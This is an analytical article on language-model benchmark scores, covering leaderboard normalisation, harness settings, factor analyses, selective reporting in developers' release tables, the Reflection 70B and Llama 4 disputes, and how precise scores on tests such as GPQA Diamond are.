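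People who compare scores from different sources can easily miss the conversion. In the forum post *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a user reports getting 18.61 for Llama-2-7b on MMLU-Pro, against a published 9.57. The two figures agree, because MMLU-Pro has ten options, which makes its chance level 10%, and (18.61 − 10)/90 × 100 is 9.57. The same user got 18.48 on IFEval against a published 25.19. Normalisation can't explain that gap, because IFEval has no chance level to subtract. The published score may be higher because the leaderboard used both the prompt-level and the instruction-level score, and the second is usually higher.

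Scores below chance level count as 0, so guessing can raise a model's normalised score but never make it negative. Suppose two models guess the answers to the murder mysteries and get 46% and 54%. Their normalised scores are 0 and 8, which average 4, although their raw scores average exactly the chance level of 50%.

The staff used two imaginary models and two hard tests to show how normalisation affects rankings. The models write their answers on the first test and choose between two options on the second.

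| | Written test | Two-option test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, raw | 0 | 52 | 26 |
| Model B, raw | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Model A, normalised | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Model B, normalised | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Model A is ahead on raw scores and model B on normalised ones. Hugging Face makes an arithmetic error in the normalised two-option scores, giving 0 for A and "around 1" for B. The formula gives 4 for A, and B gets 0 because it is below chance. With these corrections, B still wins by 5 to 2.

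The example also depends on the floor at zero more than the staff acknowledge. Without the floor, B's 40 would become −20, its average would be −5, and A would stay ahead. The staff call B's 40 an unlucky guess, which is plausible on a test with 50 items, where 40% is only 1.4 standard errors below 50%. On a test with 1,000 items, it would be more than six standard errors below, and B would have to be doing something systematically wrong, such as misreading the question, but the floor would still raise its score to zero.

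Normalisation also changes how much each test counts. One extra raw point is worth one normalised point on IFEval, 1.33 on GPQA and two on the murder mysteries. It also changes which tests look hardest. For the first models, these were MATH Level 5 and MMLU-Pro in the raw averages, but GPQA replaced MMLU-Pro after normalisation because most models' GPQA scores were barely better than guessing.

### How settings change a score

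Hugging Face tested all models with the same harness so that differences in scores would come from the models. But the same setting can still suit some models better than others.

A model's score can depend on the rule for when a written answer ends. In the first version of the leaderboard, the harness cut off each GSM8K answer at the first colon. A model that began "Let's solve this step by step:" lost everything that followed, including its answer. Hugging Face found several models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, that had scored 0 on GSM8K for this reason but then did well on the much harder problems in MATH Level 5.

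The second version had a similar problem with MATH. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Hugging Face found in February 2025 that its harness had been rejecting correct answers because of their format. When staff re-marked 3,751 submissions, the average MATH score rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

Some of the published scores had looked suspicious before that. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reproduces leaderboard data in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct got 1% on MATH Level 5 and its predecessor, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, got 38%. Google's Gemma-2-27B also got 1%. A marking fault is a more likely explanation than Alibaba's newer model being so much worse at mathematics. Since MATH was one of six tests, the missing 37 points would have lowered the newer model's overall average by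 about six points. Hugging Face had also noticed in 2024 that chat versions of models sometimes did much worse on MATH than their base models, and suggested that chat training impaired their mathematics by making them too wordy. Some of that loss may have come from the marking.

Scores also depend on the chat template. Developers train instruction-tuned models on conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends. A chat template adds these markers to the test prompt so that it matches the training format. Hugging Face began using templates in the second version of its leaderboard. For instruction-tuned models, it also presented the solved examples as earlier turns of the conversation, with three examples for BBH, four for MATH and five for MMLU-Pro.

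A model can fail one test for reasons that seem to have little to do with ability. In the results table for Hugging Face's leaderboard, the community model PHI-4-Hindi, tested without a chat template, scored 0.8 on IFEval and 52.5 on BBH. Yi-6B, a much smaller base model with no training in following instructions, scored 28.9 on IFEval and 19.4 on BBH. The table lists no cause for PHI-4-Hindi's low IFEval score, but the missing template may explain it. If PHI-4-Hindi had scored 60 on IFEval, its average would have been 37 instead of 27.

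The choice between option probabilities and written reasoning probably matters most for GPQA. The best raw GPQA score on the second version of Hugging Face's leaderboard was about 47%, or 29.4 after normalisation. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) reports scores of up to 80.3% on 446 GPQA questions from HELM Capabilities, a Stanford leaderboard on which models write out their answers. The top scorer there, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, reasons at length before answering. It is also newer and stronger than any model on Hugging Face's leaderboard, so the 33-point gap reflects both better models and a different test method. The lowest score on HELM was 16.8%, about four standard errors below chance, which may be due to unreadable answers. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where models didn't write out their GPQA answers, the lowest score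 was 21%.

Hugging Face also seems to have pooled all three versions of GPQA for its leaderboard. The raw scores in the table are all multiples of 1/1192, and the Diamond, main and extended versions have 1,192 questions in total (198 + 448 + 546). Because the smaller versions are subsets of the larger ones, each Diamond question counts three times, and the Diamond questions make up about half of the score. A leaderboard score of 47% is therefore based on different questions and marking from the Diamond scores that companies now advertise, so the two should not appear in the same column.

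Llama-3-70B had a normalised GPQA score of 19.67 as a base model and only 4.92 after instruction tuning. Its raw score fell from about 40% to 29%. Hugging Face staff were puzzled and wondered whether Meta's extensive instruction tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge.

The score is weak evidence that Llama lost knowledge during instruction tuning, though it may have. The tuned model had learned to answer conversationally, often explaining first, but the harness scored it only on the probabilities it gave the answer options. Tuning may have changed how those probabilities reflect the model's knowledge. The same model got 52% on MMLU-Pro, another test of knowledge, where guessing earns 10%. Instruction tuning also need not lower GPQA scores much, as 01.AI's Yi-1.5-34B scored 15.4 as a base model and 15.3 as a chat model. A test with written answers before and after tuning would be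 a better way to find out whether Llama had lost knowledge.

Hugging Face warns that scores may vary slightly even with the batch size, the number of prompts the computer processes at once. This is because batch size changes the padding, the filler that brings all the prompts in a batch to the same length.

### What does the average measure?

Each test counts for one sixth of the average. *AI Cartography* (2026) analyses the leaderboard's data and reports 87.9 million answers from 4,287 models, or about 20,500 per model. Only 541 of each model's answers come from IFEval, but IFEval has the same weight in the average as MMLU-Pro, which has thousands of questions.

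The results of two community models, both apparently built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, show how much this can matter. These are their normalised scores:

| | QWEN-14B-B100 | Qwen-2.5-14B-Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.6 | 58.3 |
| MATH Level 5 | 54.4 | 33.3 |
| BBH | 49.8 | 49.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| GPQA | 13.4 | 15.0 |
| MuSR | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| **Average** | 41.9 | 36.3 |

The first model is well ahead overall, but its whole lead comes from IFEval and MATH. On the other four tests the second model is slightly ahead, with an average of 31.5 against 29.9. IFEval and MATH are the two tests on which models write their answers instead of choosing from options, and Hugging Face used a chat template for the first model but not for the second. So the lead may reflect better training, the chat template or both. Someone who wants a model to write structured reports would probably choose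 the first, but these scores give no reason to prefer it for multiple-choice questions.

An average makes more sense if all the tests measure roughly the same thing. Researchers have looked into this with factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed to study intelligence and personality. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden quantities, called factors, plus an error:

score on a task = weight₁ × factor₁ + weight₂ × factor₂ + … + error

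Researchers see only the scores, and they use software to look for factors and weights that reproduce the correlations between tasks. If people who are good at algebra also tend to be good at geometry but not at spelling, algebra and geometry will get large weights on one factor and spelling on another.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac applied the method to the first version of the leaderboard in 2024, in a study that Kearns describes. They started with 3,862 models and cut them to 591, because many were near-copies of one another. They found one general factor, which they called "Artificial General Ability", that carried a large weight on every test and accounted for 66% of the variance in the scores. They also found a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. They had expected separate factors like those in a well-known theory of human intelligence, such as reasoning and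 quantitative knowledge, but that structure didn't fit the data.

Other researchers found similar results with other data. Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models in 2023 and found three factors. The most important had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters, the values set during training. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues applied a related method to 77 models and found that a single component explained about 80% of the variation.

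Kearns suspects that the general factor mostly reflects model size. Bigger models tend to do better at everything, so any search for a common cause will find one, and calling it an ability would be misleading. He tested this on BBH scores, divided into 19 tasks, for 4,395 models from the second leaderboard.

Scores on these tasks rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.64 between two tasks. Correlations ranged from 0.11, between a task about sports and one about who is lying, to 0.93, between two tasks that both involve looking up the properties of listed objects. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Model size explained about 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

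Kearns then built a statistical model in which a language model's size directly influences the factors, and scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases, flattening near chance level and near 100%. In this model, two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, and a smaller one with 14% replaced the dominant factor. The first mattered most for simple tasks such as counting objects, and it began to rise in fairly small models. The second mattered most for tasks such as detecting sarcasm and judging causes. The third showed up mainly in the largest models and mattered for tasks with many steps, such as tracking shuffled objects.

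Kearns concludes that taking size into account shows that the general factor is an illusion, but his own results suggest that the S-shaped curve, rather than size, broke up the dominant factor. When he fitted a version with the curve but without size, it gave nearly the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. Size also explains only part of what the tasks have in common. When he removed its effect from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

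The curve is a sensible choice. Suppose a small model scores 51% on an easy two-option task and 50% on a hard one, a medium model 90% and 52%, and a large model 98% and 85%. A single ability could explain all these scores, but a straight line fits the relation between the two tasks badly. The number of factors an analysis finds therefore depends partly on the shape of curve the researcher assumes, so treating those factors as real, separate abilities is risky.

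The sample is also a problem, because factor analysis works best when the cases are independent, and many entries on the leaderboard were variants or mixtures of the same few base models. Two of them, T-VisStar-7B-v0.1 and T-VisStar-v0.1, have identical scores on all six tests. Ilić and Gignac removed such duplicates as far as they could, whereas Kearns removed only models with missing results. Some of the correlation between tasks may reflect which company's base model a developer started from.

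Still, in all these studies, most of the tasks overlapped a lot, and larger models did better on most of them. The studies are less informative about the average of the six tests in the second version, because Ilić and Gignac used the older tests and Kearns used only BBH. Hugging Face reported that BBH and MMLU-Pro scores were closely related, and that both tended to agree with votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two anonymous answers. It also reported that scores on the other tests did not always follow the same pattern.

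MuSR can rank models differently from the people who use them. In the data that *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* reproduces, DeepSeek's 67B chat model has a raw MuSR score of 51%, compared with 42% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. On Chatbot Arena, the DeepSeek model was rated 1077 and the Qwen model 1259, so users would be expected to prefer Qwen about three times out of four. This doesn't make MuSR a bad test, since people who vote on chatbots rarely ask about murder mysteries. But it does mean that the average combines some scores that mostly repeat each other with others that order the models differently. A 15-point difference in the average very likely reflects a real difference in general strength, at least if the marking worked, but a two-point difference may only reflect how much weight IFEval was given.

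### No credit for "I don't know"

None of the leaderboard's six tests rewards a model for admitting that it doesn't know the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes this objection to benchmarks in general. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that doesn't, so developers who want high scores have a reason to train their models to bluff. The paper finds that MATH and MuSR give no credit for "I don't know", and that MMLU-Pro, GPQA and IFEval generally give none either.

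Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. Model A can reliably answer 50 and responds "I don't know" to the rest, so it scores 50. Model B can reliably answer only 40, but it guesses on the other 60 and gets 15 right, so it scores 55 and ranks above Model A.

Normalisation does not change the order, even though it subtracts the score expected from guessing. A's 50 becomes 33.3 and B's 55 becomes 40. The formula subtracts the same 25 points from both models, although only B guessed. A model that could answer 20 questions correctly and declined the rest would get 0, the same as a model that could answer none.

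Some exams for people deal with guessing by deducting a fraction of a point for each wrong answer, usually a third of a point when there are four options. Model B would lose 15 points for its 45 wrong answers and score 40, while Model A, which has no wrong answers, would keep its 50. For a model that answers every question, this rule gives the normalised score. The two methods differ only for models that sometimes decline to answer, which are the models the objection is about.

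On the Open LLM Leaderboard, models could not decline multiple-choice questions because the harness always took the most probable option as the answer, so caution did not lower a model's score on them. The objection applies more strongly to MATH, and to GPQA or MuSR when testers let the model write its answer, as most now do.

IFEval can fail a model that admits it can't do a task. Most of its prompts ask for a piece of writing, so "I don't know" would rarely be a sensible reply. But one prompt asks for a summary of the Wikipedia article about Raymond III of Tripoli, which a model without web access can't read. If the model says so in a sentence, it fails. The admission would pass only if it ran to 300 words, highlighted three sections and contained no commas.

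## How do developers use the scores to promote their models?

Companies usually announce a new language model with a table comparing its benchmark scores with those of rival models. Because the company selling the new model chooses the tests, the rivals and the settings, the table can mislead even if every score is correct. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, by contrast, Hugging Face ran every test on every model.

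### A release table from September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* fill 40 rows and six columns. Two columns are for OpenAI's own models, three for models from its competitor Anthropic and one for a Google model. IFEval, BBH and MuSR do not appear. GPQA does, in its Diamond version:

| Model | Developer | GPQA Diamond (%) |
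|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 96.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 94.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 93.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 93.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 92.6 |

Astra comes first, but its lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash is 0.7 points, which is one or two of the 198 questions.

None of the announcement's 17 footnotes gives a source for the rivals' GPQA scores, so it is unclear whether OpenAI ran the test itself or copied figures that Anthropic and Google had published. By contrast, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025) states in its notes that all the rivals' figures were self-reported, meaning that each model's developer had published them.

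The source of a score matters because published scores for the same model differ. OpenAI reports 94.6% for its older GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, about a Chinese model from July 2026, lists it at 94.1% in its release table. Vals AI, an independent testing company, reports 95.2% in *GPQA Diamond*. This 1.1-point range is larger than the gap between the scores of Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

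OpenAI notes below the tables that each score is the "maximum at any effort". Effort is a setting that controls how long a model reasons before it answers, and higher effort makes the user wait longer and pay more. Astra's scores in two rows may come from different settings. Taking the highest score also favors lucky runs. If a model's true score were 95% at each of five settings and chance typically moved a run by one point, the highest of the five runs would average about 96.2%. Moonshot's table avoids the problem by naming one effort level for each model at the top of its column.

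Several footnotes describe differences in how the models were tested. On FrontierCode, a programming test, Astra received extra instructions to write clean code and avoid needless test files, though OpenAI says it did not optimize these instructions for the test. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for its own models and says this had little impact. The Claude Fable scores on that test come from Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards. Google's later table for Gemini 4 repeats Astra's ExploitGym score of 42.4% with no note about the time limit.

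On a set of recent flaws in the Chrome browser, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, a sevenfold improvement. OpenAI explains in a footnote that a limit of 300 turns held Sol back, and that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Compared with that score, the improvement is a little over threefold.

The table also has many blank cells. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a score in only eight of the 40 rows, and in 13 rows no competitor has a score. For three of those 13, OpenAI says the Fable models refuse most of the questions, but that does not explain why Opus 5 and Gemini have no scores. However, OpenAI did include five rows in which a Claude model beats Astra. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Astra got 57.2% with tools and Fable 5.1 got 65.0%.

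### Which of the four tests do developers still report?

Google no longer features any of the four benchmarks. The table that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 4 in autumn 2026 has 17 rows, mostly for long practical tasks such as operating a computer or running a simulated vending business. A year earlier, the company still reported GPQA Diamond scores. Kellogg (2025), in *Gemini 3 model card leaked*, transcribed a table in which Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 88.1%.

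Testing companies are dropping GPQA too. Vals AI no longer runs it on new models because it considers the test saturated, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists GPQA Diamond among its legacy evaluations.

GPQA is more popular with developers who let anyone download their models. Hugging Face's *HF Hub Benchmark Dashboard* had 50 GPQA entries in June 2026. In July, the Korean company Upstage reported in *Solar Open 2* that its new model scored 86.3% on GPQA Diamond. Upstage's table includes a score for the newer IFBench but none for IFEval, BBH or MuSR.

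These differences probably arise because a benchmark helps to sell a model only if it shows a clear gap between models. The GPQA scores in OpenAI's table range from 92.6% to 96.0%, which gives customers little reason to switch. Upstage can still advertise a gain of 20 points on the same test because its previous model scored 66.2%.

### How a correct score can mislead

Chan argued in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct, but that the headlines based on them often mislead. He works on model evaluations, and his examples come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

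The simplest way is to choose which test results to publish. If two models are equally good and luck decides which one wins each of 20 tests, each will win about ten, and both companies can publish a table that shows only wins. Chan points out that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o used only six of the ten standard tests that Anthropic had used for Claude 3 Opus shortly before, and he wonders whether GPT-4o lost on the other four.

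Even an independent average depends on the choice of tests. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in October 2026, but lost that place within days when Artificial Analysis changed the tests. On the new version, it was 12 points behind the leader (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra by 65.7 to 61.2 on the version in OpenAI's table, but Astra leads by 57 to 49 on the newer version in Google's table. Artificial Analysis now relies mainly on private questions or answers, so some models may have lost an advantage they had on public ones. But it also changed the subjects and the difficulty, and the total scores don't show how much each change affected the results.

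A developer can also compare its model with a weak or old rival. In March 2024 Anthropic reported 50.4% on GPQA for Claude 3 Opus against 35.7% for GPT-4. That was the original GPT-4, released a year earlier, although OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo. Chan found that Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the tests for which he had both scores, and that Opus was only slightly ahead on GPQA. He does not accuse Anthropic of deceit, since OpenAI often updated its models without publishing new scores. A comparison can also be out of date because of when models are released. Google compares Gemini 4 Carbon with Fable 5.1, but ARC Prize's *Results* dates Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 to 9 November 2026 and Carbon to 10 November. Google could hardly have tested Fable 5.2 in a day, but its table was still out of date for anyone who read it that week.

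The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Pass@1 is the share of questions that a model gets right in a single attempt. Pass@3 counts a question as solved if any of three attempts is right. With majority voting, the model answers several times and its most common answer counts. If a model has a 60% chance of getting a question right on each attempt, at least two of three attempts will be right about 65% of the time, and at least one will be right 94% of the time.

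Pass@3 counts a question as correct if any of three attempts is right, so random guessing would score about 58% on a test with four options per question. Wizwand's *General Knowledge on GPQA Diamond (Pass@3)*, a page of collected results, lists a small model called HY-0.5B at 47.0%. A reader who mistook that for an ordinary GPQA score would think the model knew a fair amount of science, when three random guesses would have done better. The model may have scored below chance because it repeated the same wrong answer or because some of its answers were unreadable.

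In its 2025 table for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google listed single and multiple attempts in separate rows. On single attempts at GPQA Diamond, Gemini scored 84.0%, xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80.2% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 78.2%. With multiple attempts, Grok scored 84.6% and Claude 84.8%, while Gemini had no score. Listing each model's highest figure in one row would have moved Gemini from first to third. Anthropic or xAI could have used such a row to show customers a win over Gemini that came from extra attempts. A comparison that uses several attempts can still be fair if every model gets them. On one of the physics tests in Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), for example, all the results are pass@8.

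Other test settings can also differ between models. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, using chain of thought, but the rivals' scores in the same chart came from runs without it. Under the same conditions as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which reduced its lead over Claude 3 Opus (86.8%) from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI mentioned the chain of thought in the caption, but not that the other models were tested without it.

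Outsiders often can't tell which settings produced a score. In the forum post *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a user reports that Google's published scores for two Gemini models, 82.8% and 86.4%, were three to four points above the user's own results, and asks how Google ran the test. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* briefly explains how the company runs it. The company gives each model five attempts at all 198 questions, averages the 990 results, and publishes the sampling settings and the way it shuffles the answer options.

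IFEval scores can be strict or loose, and can be measured at prompt or instruction level. A model list hosted on Hugging Face gives Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B an IFEval score of 92.6 without saying which kind it is. That choice alone moved GPT-4's score by more than eight points, so a developer who compares its own loose instruction-level score with a rival's strict prompt-level score can gain about as much without improving the model.

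Finally, the company may have tested a different version from the one customers get. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly from its test results, which came from a research environment or its programming interface. The difference could be large for Claude Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that outside testers found the public model refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Moonshot's table labels its Fable 5 scores "w/ fallback" for this reason. It is legitimate to report either the stronger model's score without fallback or a score with fallback, which measures what a customer would have received.

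### Reflection 70B

In early September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the small New York company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". It was supposed to be Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, further trained to check its own answers. Shumer published high scores for it on GPQA, IFEval and four other tests.

Artificial Analysis challenged the claim about a day later. It had downloaded the model and found that its MMLU score matched that of the older Llama 3 70B and was well below that of Llama 3.1 70B, as VentureBeat (2024) reported. Shumer said that something had gone wrong when his team uploaded the model. He gave Artificial Analysis access to a private version, which did better but still fell short of the launch scores. The testers added that they could not verify which model they were using. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, then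 admitted that he could not reproduce the scores he had given Shumer.

About a month after the launch, Chaudhary published corrected scores, along with the model, its training data and the test code. VentureBeat lists both sets:

| | Launch (%) | Corrected (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 55.3 | 55.6 | +0.3 |
| IFEval | 90.13 | 87.63 | −2.5 |
| MMLU | 89.9 | 90.94 | +1.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91 | 89.02 | −2.0 |
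| MATH | 79.7 | 70.8 | −8.9 |
| GSM8K | 99.2 | 95.22 | −4.0 |

Chaudhary blamed a bug in the test code, which mishandled responses from an outside service and raised scores on tests such as MATH and GSM8K. He also said he had checked the training data and found no significant overlap with the tests.

Chaudhary produced the corrected column himself, so it is not an independent result. Artificial Analysis's early finding was about MMLU, so it neither confirms nor refutes the GPQA and IFEval scores. Sceptics also noted that a month was long enough to train a new model to fit the story. Yuchen Jin, whose company had hosted Reflection 70B, objected that Chaudhary claimed to have reproduced all but two of the original scores when at least four had changed.

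None of this proves fraud. A real bug, a botched upload and a rushed launch could explain most of it, and the MMLU and GPQA scores rose slightly in the second set. But the people who downloaded Reflection 70B in the first week got a model that did not match the advertised one. They found out quickly because anyone could download and test the model. When a developer offers a model only online, testers depend on the developer to serve them the same version that it tested.

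### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and users soon complained that it did not live up to its scores. Some accused the company of training it on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, publicly denied this the same month.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better numbers. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved.

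For example, a developer might have one version of a model tuned for conversation, which scores 90% on IFEval and 60% on GPQA, and another tuned for reasoning, which scores 75% and 70%. If the developer's table lists 90% and 70% under a single name, both scores are real, but neither version achieved both.

Al-Dahle denied training on test questions, and LeCun described picking a different model version for each test, so both statements could be true. LeCun named no test in the remarks that The Decoder reports, so his words are not evidence that Meta's GPQA or IFEval score in particular was wrong.

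The weight this statement deserves is also debatable. LeCun was one of Meta's most senior scientists and had little to gain from inventing a scandal at the company. But he was leaving after a dispute over the direction of its research, and he says he had almost nothing to do with its language models after the first Llama. He may have been repeating what colleagues told him.

### Do outside tests confirm the developers' scores?

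Reflection 70B and Llama 4 became famous because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often developers inflate their scores. Epoch AI looked at more ordinary cases. It took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the published GPQA Diamond score with its own run:

| Model | Published (%) | Epoch AI (%) | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
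| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch divided the difference by the standard error of Epoch's own score. For GPT-5 this gives 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, 59% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when that probability is below 5%, which requires a difference of nearly two standard errors. The lowest probability for any model was 32%, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large. Epoch concludes that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

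The test is too weak to give that conclusion much support. With a standard error of 2.6 points, a published score has to be about five points too high for the difference to be significant. Under Epoch's own assumptions, if a developer had added three points to its score, the test would detect it only about one time in five. Three points is a large difference on a leaderboard where the top models are one point apart.

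Epoch could have made the comparison more sensitive. Most of its standard error comes from the choice of questions, but Epoch and the developers used the same 198, so an unusually hard or easy set would have shifted both scores together. The standard error should include only chance variation between runs, which is usually smaller, especially after averaging many runs. Epoch's method also leaves out chance variation in the developer's run, which alone would make the standard error too small.

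Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points in the developers' favor. This count excludes Mistral, which had published no GPQA score for its model, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company endorsed. Chance alone would make at least six of seven scores higher about one time in 16, so this is only weak evidence that developers' scores run high. The difference could also arise without cheating, since a developer knows which prompt and settings suit its own model. The table does make it unlikely that scores for leading models on this test were commonly inflated by ten points.

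Llama 4 Maverick has the largest gap in a developer's favour, which fits LeCun's account, but a gap of one standard error could easily arise by chance. Epoch tested only GPQA Diamond, so this comparison would not show whether Meta picked special versions of the model for other tests.

Epoch's table covers models released between 2023 and 2025. For three newer models, the difference is if anything reversed, with outside testers measuring slightly higher scores than the developers reported. AI Stats lists 94.3% as Google's own figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Vals AI measured 95.5%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports 94.6% and Vals AI 95.2%. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports 96.0% and Artificial Analysis 96.3%. Three models are a small sample, and the testers may have used different settings from the developers.

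However, agreement between two runs cannot rule out contamination, because both use the same questions. If a model had memorised the answers to 20 GPQA questions, it would get those 20 right in both the developer's run and Epoch's.

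## How exact is a score, and can the tests still separate the best models?

Even when a developer reports a score honestly and outsiders reproduce it, the score still has a margin of error. Applying the standard error formula to each of the four tests at a plausible score gives these figures:

| Test | Items | Score (%) | Standard error (points) | Lead needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 85 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
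| MuSR | 756 | 50 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| IFEval (prompt level) | 541 | 90 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| BBH | 6,511 | 90 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The last column shows how far one model must lead another for the difference to be statistically significant, if both score near the listed score and the reader knows only their totals. Both scores contain chance error, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 times that of a single score. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96 times the standard error of the difference. On GPQA Diamond, a seven-point lead is 14 questions.

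*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) pools all BBH items, which makes BBH look by far the most exact. The resulting standard error of 0.4 points covers only the chance variation from drawing these questions rather than others from the same tasks. If BBH is treated as a sample of reasoning tasks in general, the sample is 23 tasks rather than 6,511 items. If a model's scores on those tasks typically differ from its average by ten points, the standard error is 10/√23, or about two points.

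Treating each IFEval instruction as an independent item also makes the score look more exact than it is. Some of the 541 prompts contain more than one instruction, and a model that misreads a prompt may fail several of its instructions together. Running a test repeatedly doesn't make the score much more exact, since the questions stay the same.

### Comparing two models question by question

A tester who has both models' answers to each question can tell the models apart with a smaller lead than the table lists. Suppose model A gets 174 of the 198 Diamond questions right (87.9%) and model B gets 164 (82.8%). Judged by the totals, A's five-point lead is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be luck.

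Now suppose that both models got 160 questions right and both got 20 wrong, while A alone was right on 14 and B alone on four. The 180 questions with the same outcome for both models don't help to decide which is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other 18 would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. A fair coin tossed 18 times gives a split of 14 to 4 or more uneven, in either direction, only about 3% of the time, so the same five-point lead is now statistically significant.

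In general, if A alone is right on b questions and B alone on c, out of n in total, then

standard error of the difference = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

This gives a standard error of 2.1 points in the example, compared with 3.5 from the totals. It is smaller because strong models tend to miss the same questions. If A and B had disagreed on 48 questions and split them 29 to 19, the totals would have been the same but the standard error would have been 3.5 points.

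Customers can't do this calculation from release tables, which contain only totals, but researchers who run the models themselves can. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper about training models on automatically generated puzzles, compares models with a paired bootstrap. A program repeatedly draws random sets of questions from the test, with repeats allowed, and checks how often the same model comes out ahead.

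Even comparing answers question by question barely separates first place from 17th on GPQA Diamond, and it cannot separate first from second. In the final Vals AI table, dated 1 September 2026, the top 17 of 138 models are within about three points of each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 95.45%, equivalent to 189 correct answers, and the 17th model has 92.42%, or 183. If the leader got right every question that the 17th model did, plus six more, the questions on which they differ split 6 to 0. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. But if the 17th model got just one question right that the leader missed, the split is 7 to 1 and the probability rises to 7%.

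### Wrong answer keys

Faulty test items add to the error from chance. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts them into three kinds: ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys, and correct answers that the marking program rejects. In one set of mathematics problems, many answer keys treat depreciation at a constant rate as a straight line, although a fixed percentage loss each year gives a curve.

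A change in marking alone can move a model's score by more than the gap between the best models. *The Metanym Game* (2026) re-marked its own GPQA Diamond results, giving credit only when a reply ended with an explicit answer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80.8% to 77.3%. That loss of seven questions is larger than the gap between first and 17th place in Vals AI's table. Both scores are far below the 95.45% that Vals AI measured for the preview version of this model, so other settings must have had an even larger effect than the marking.

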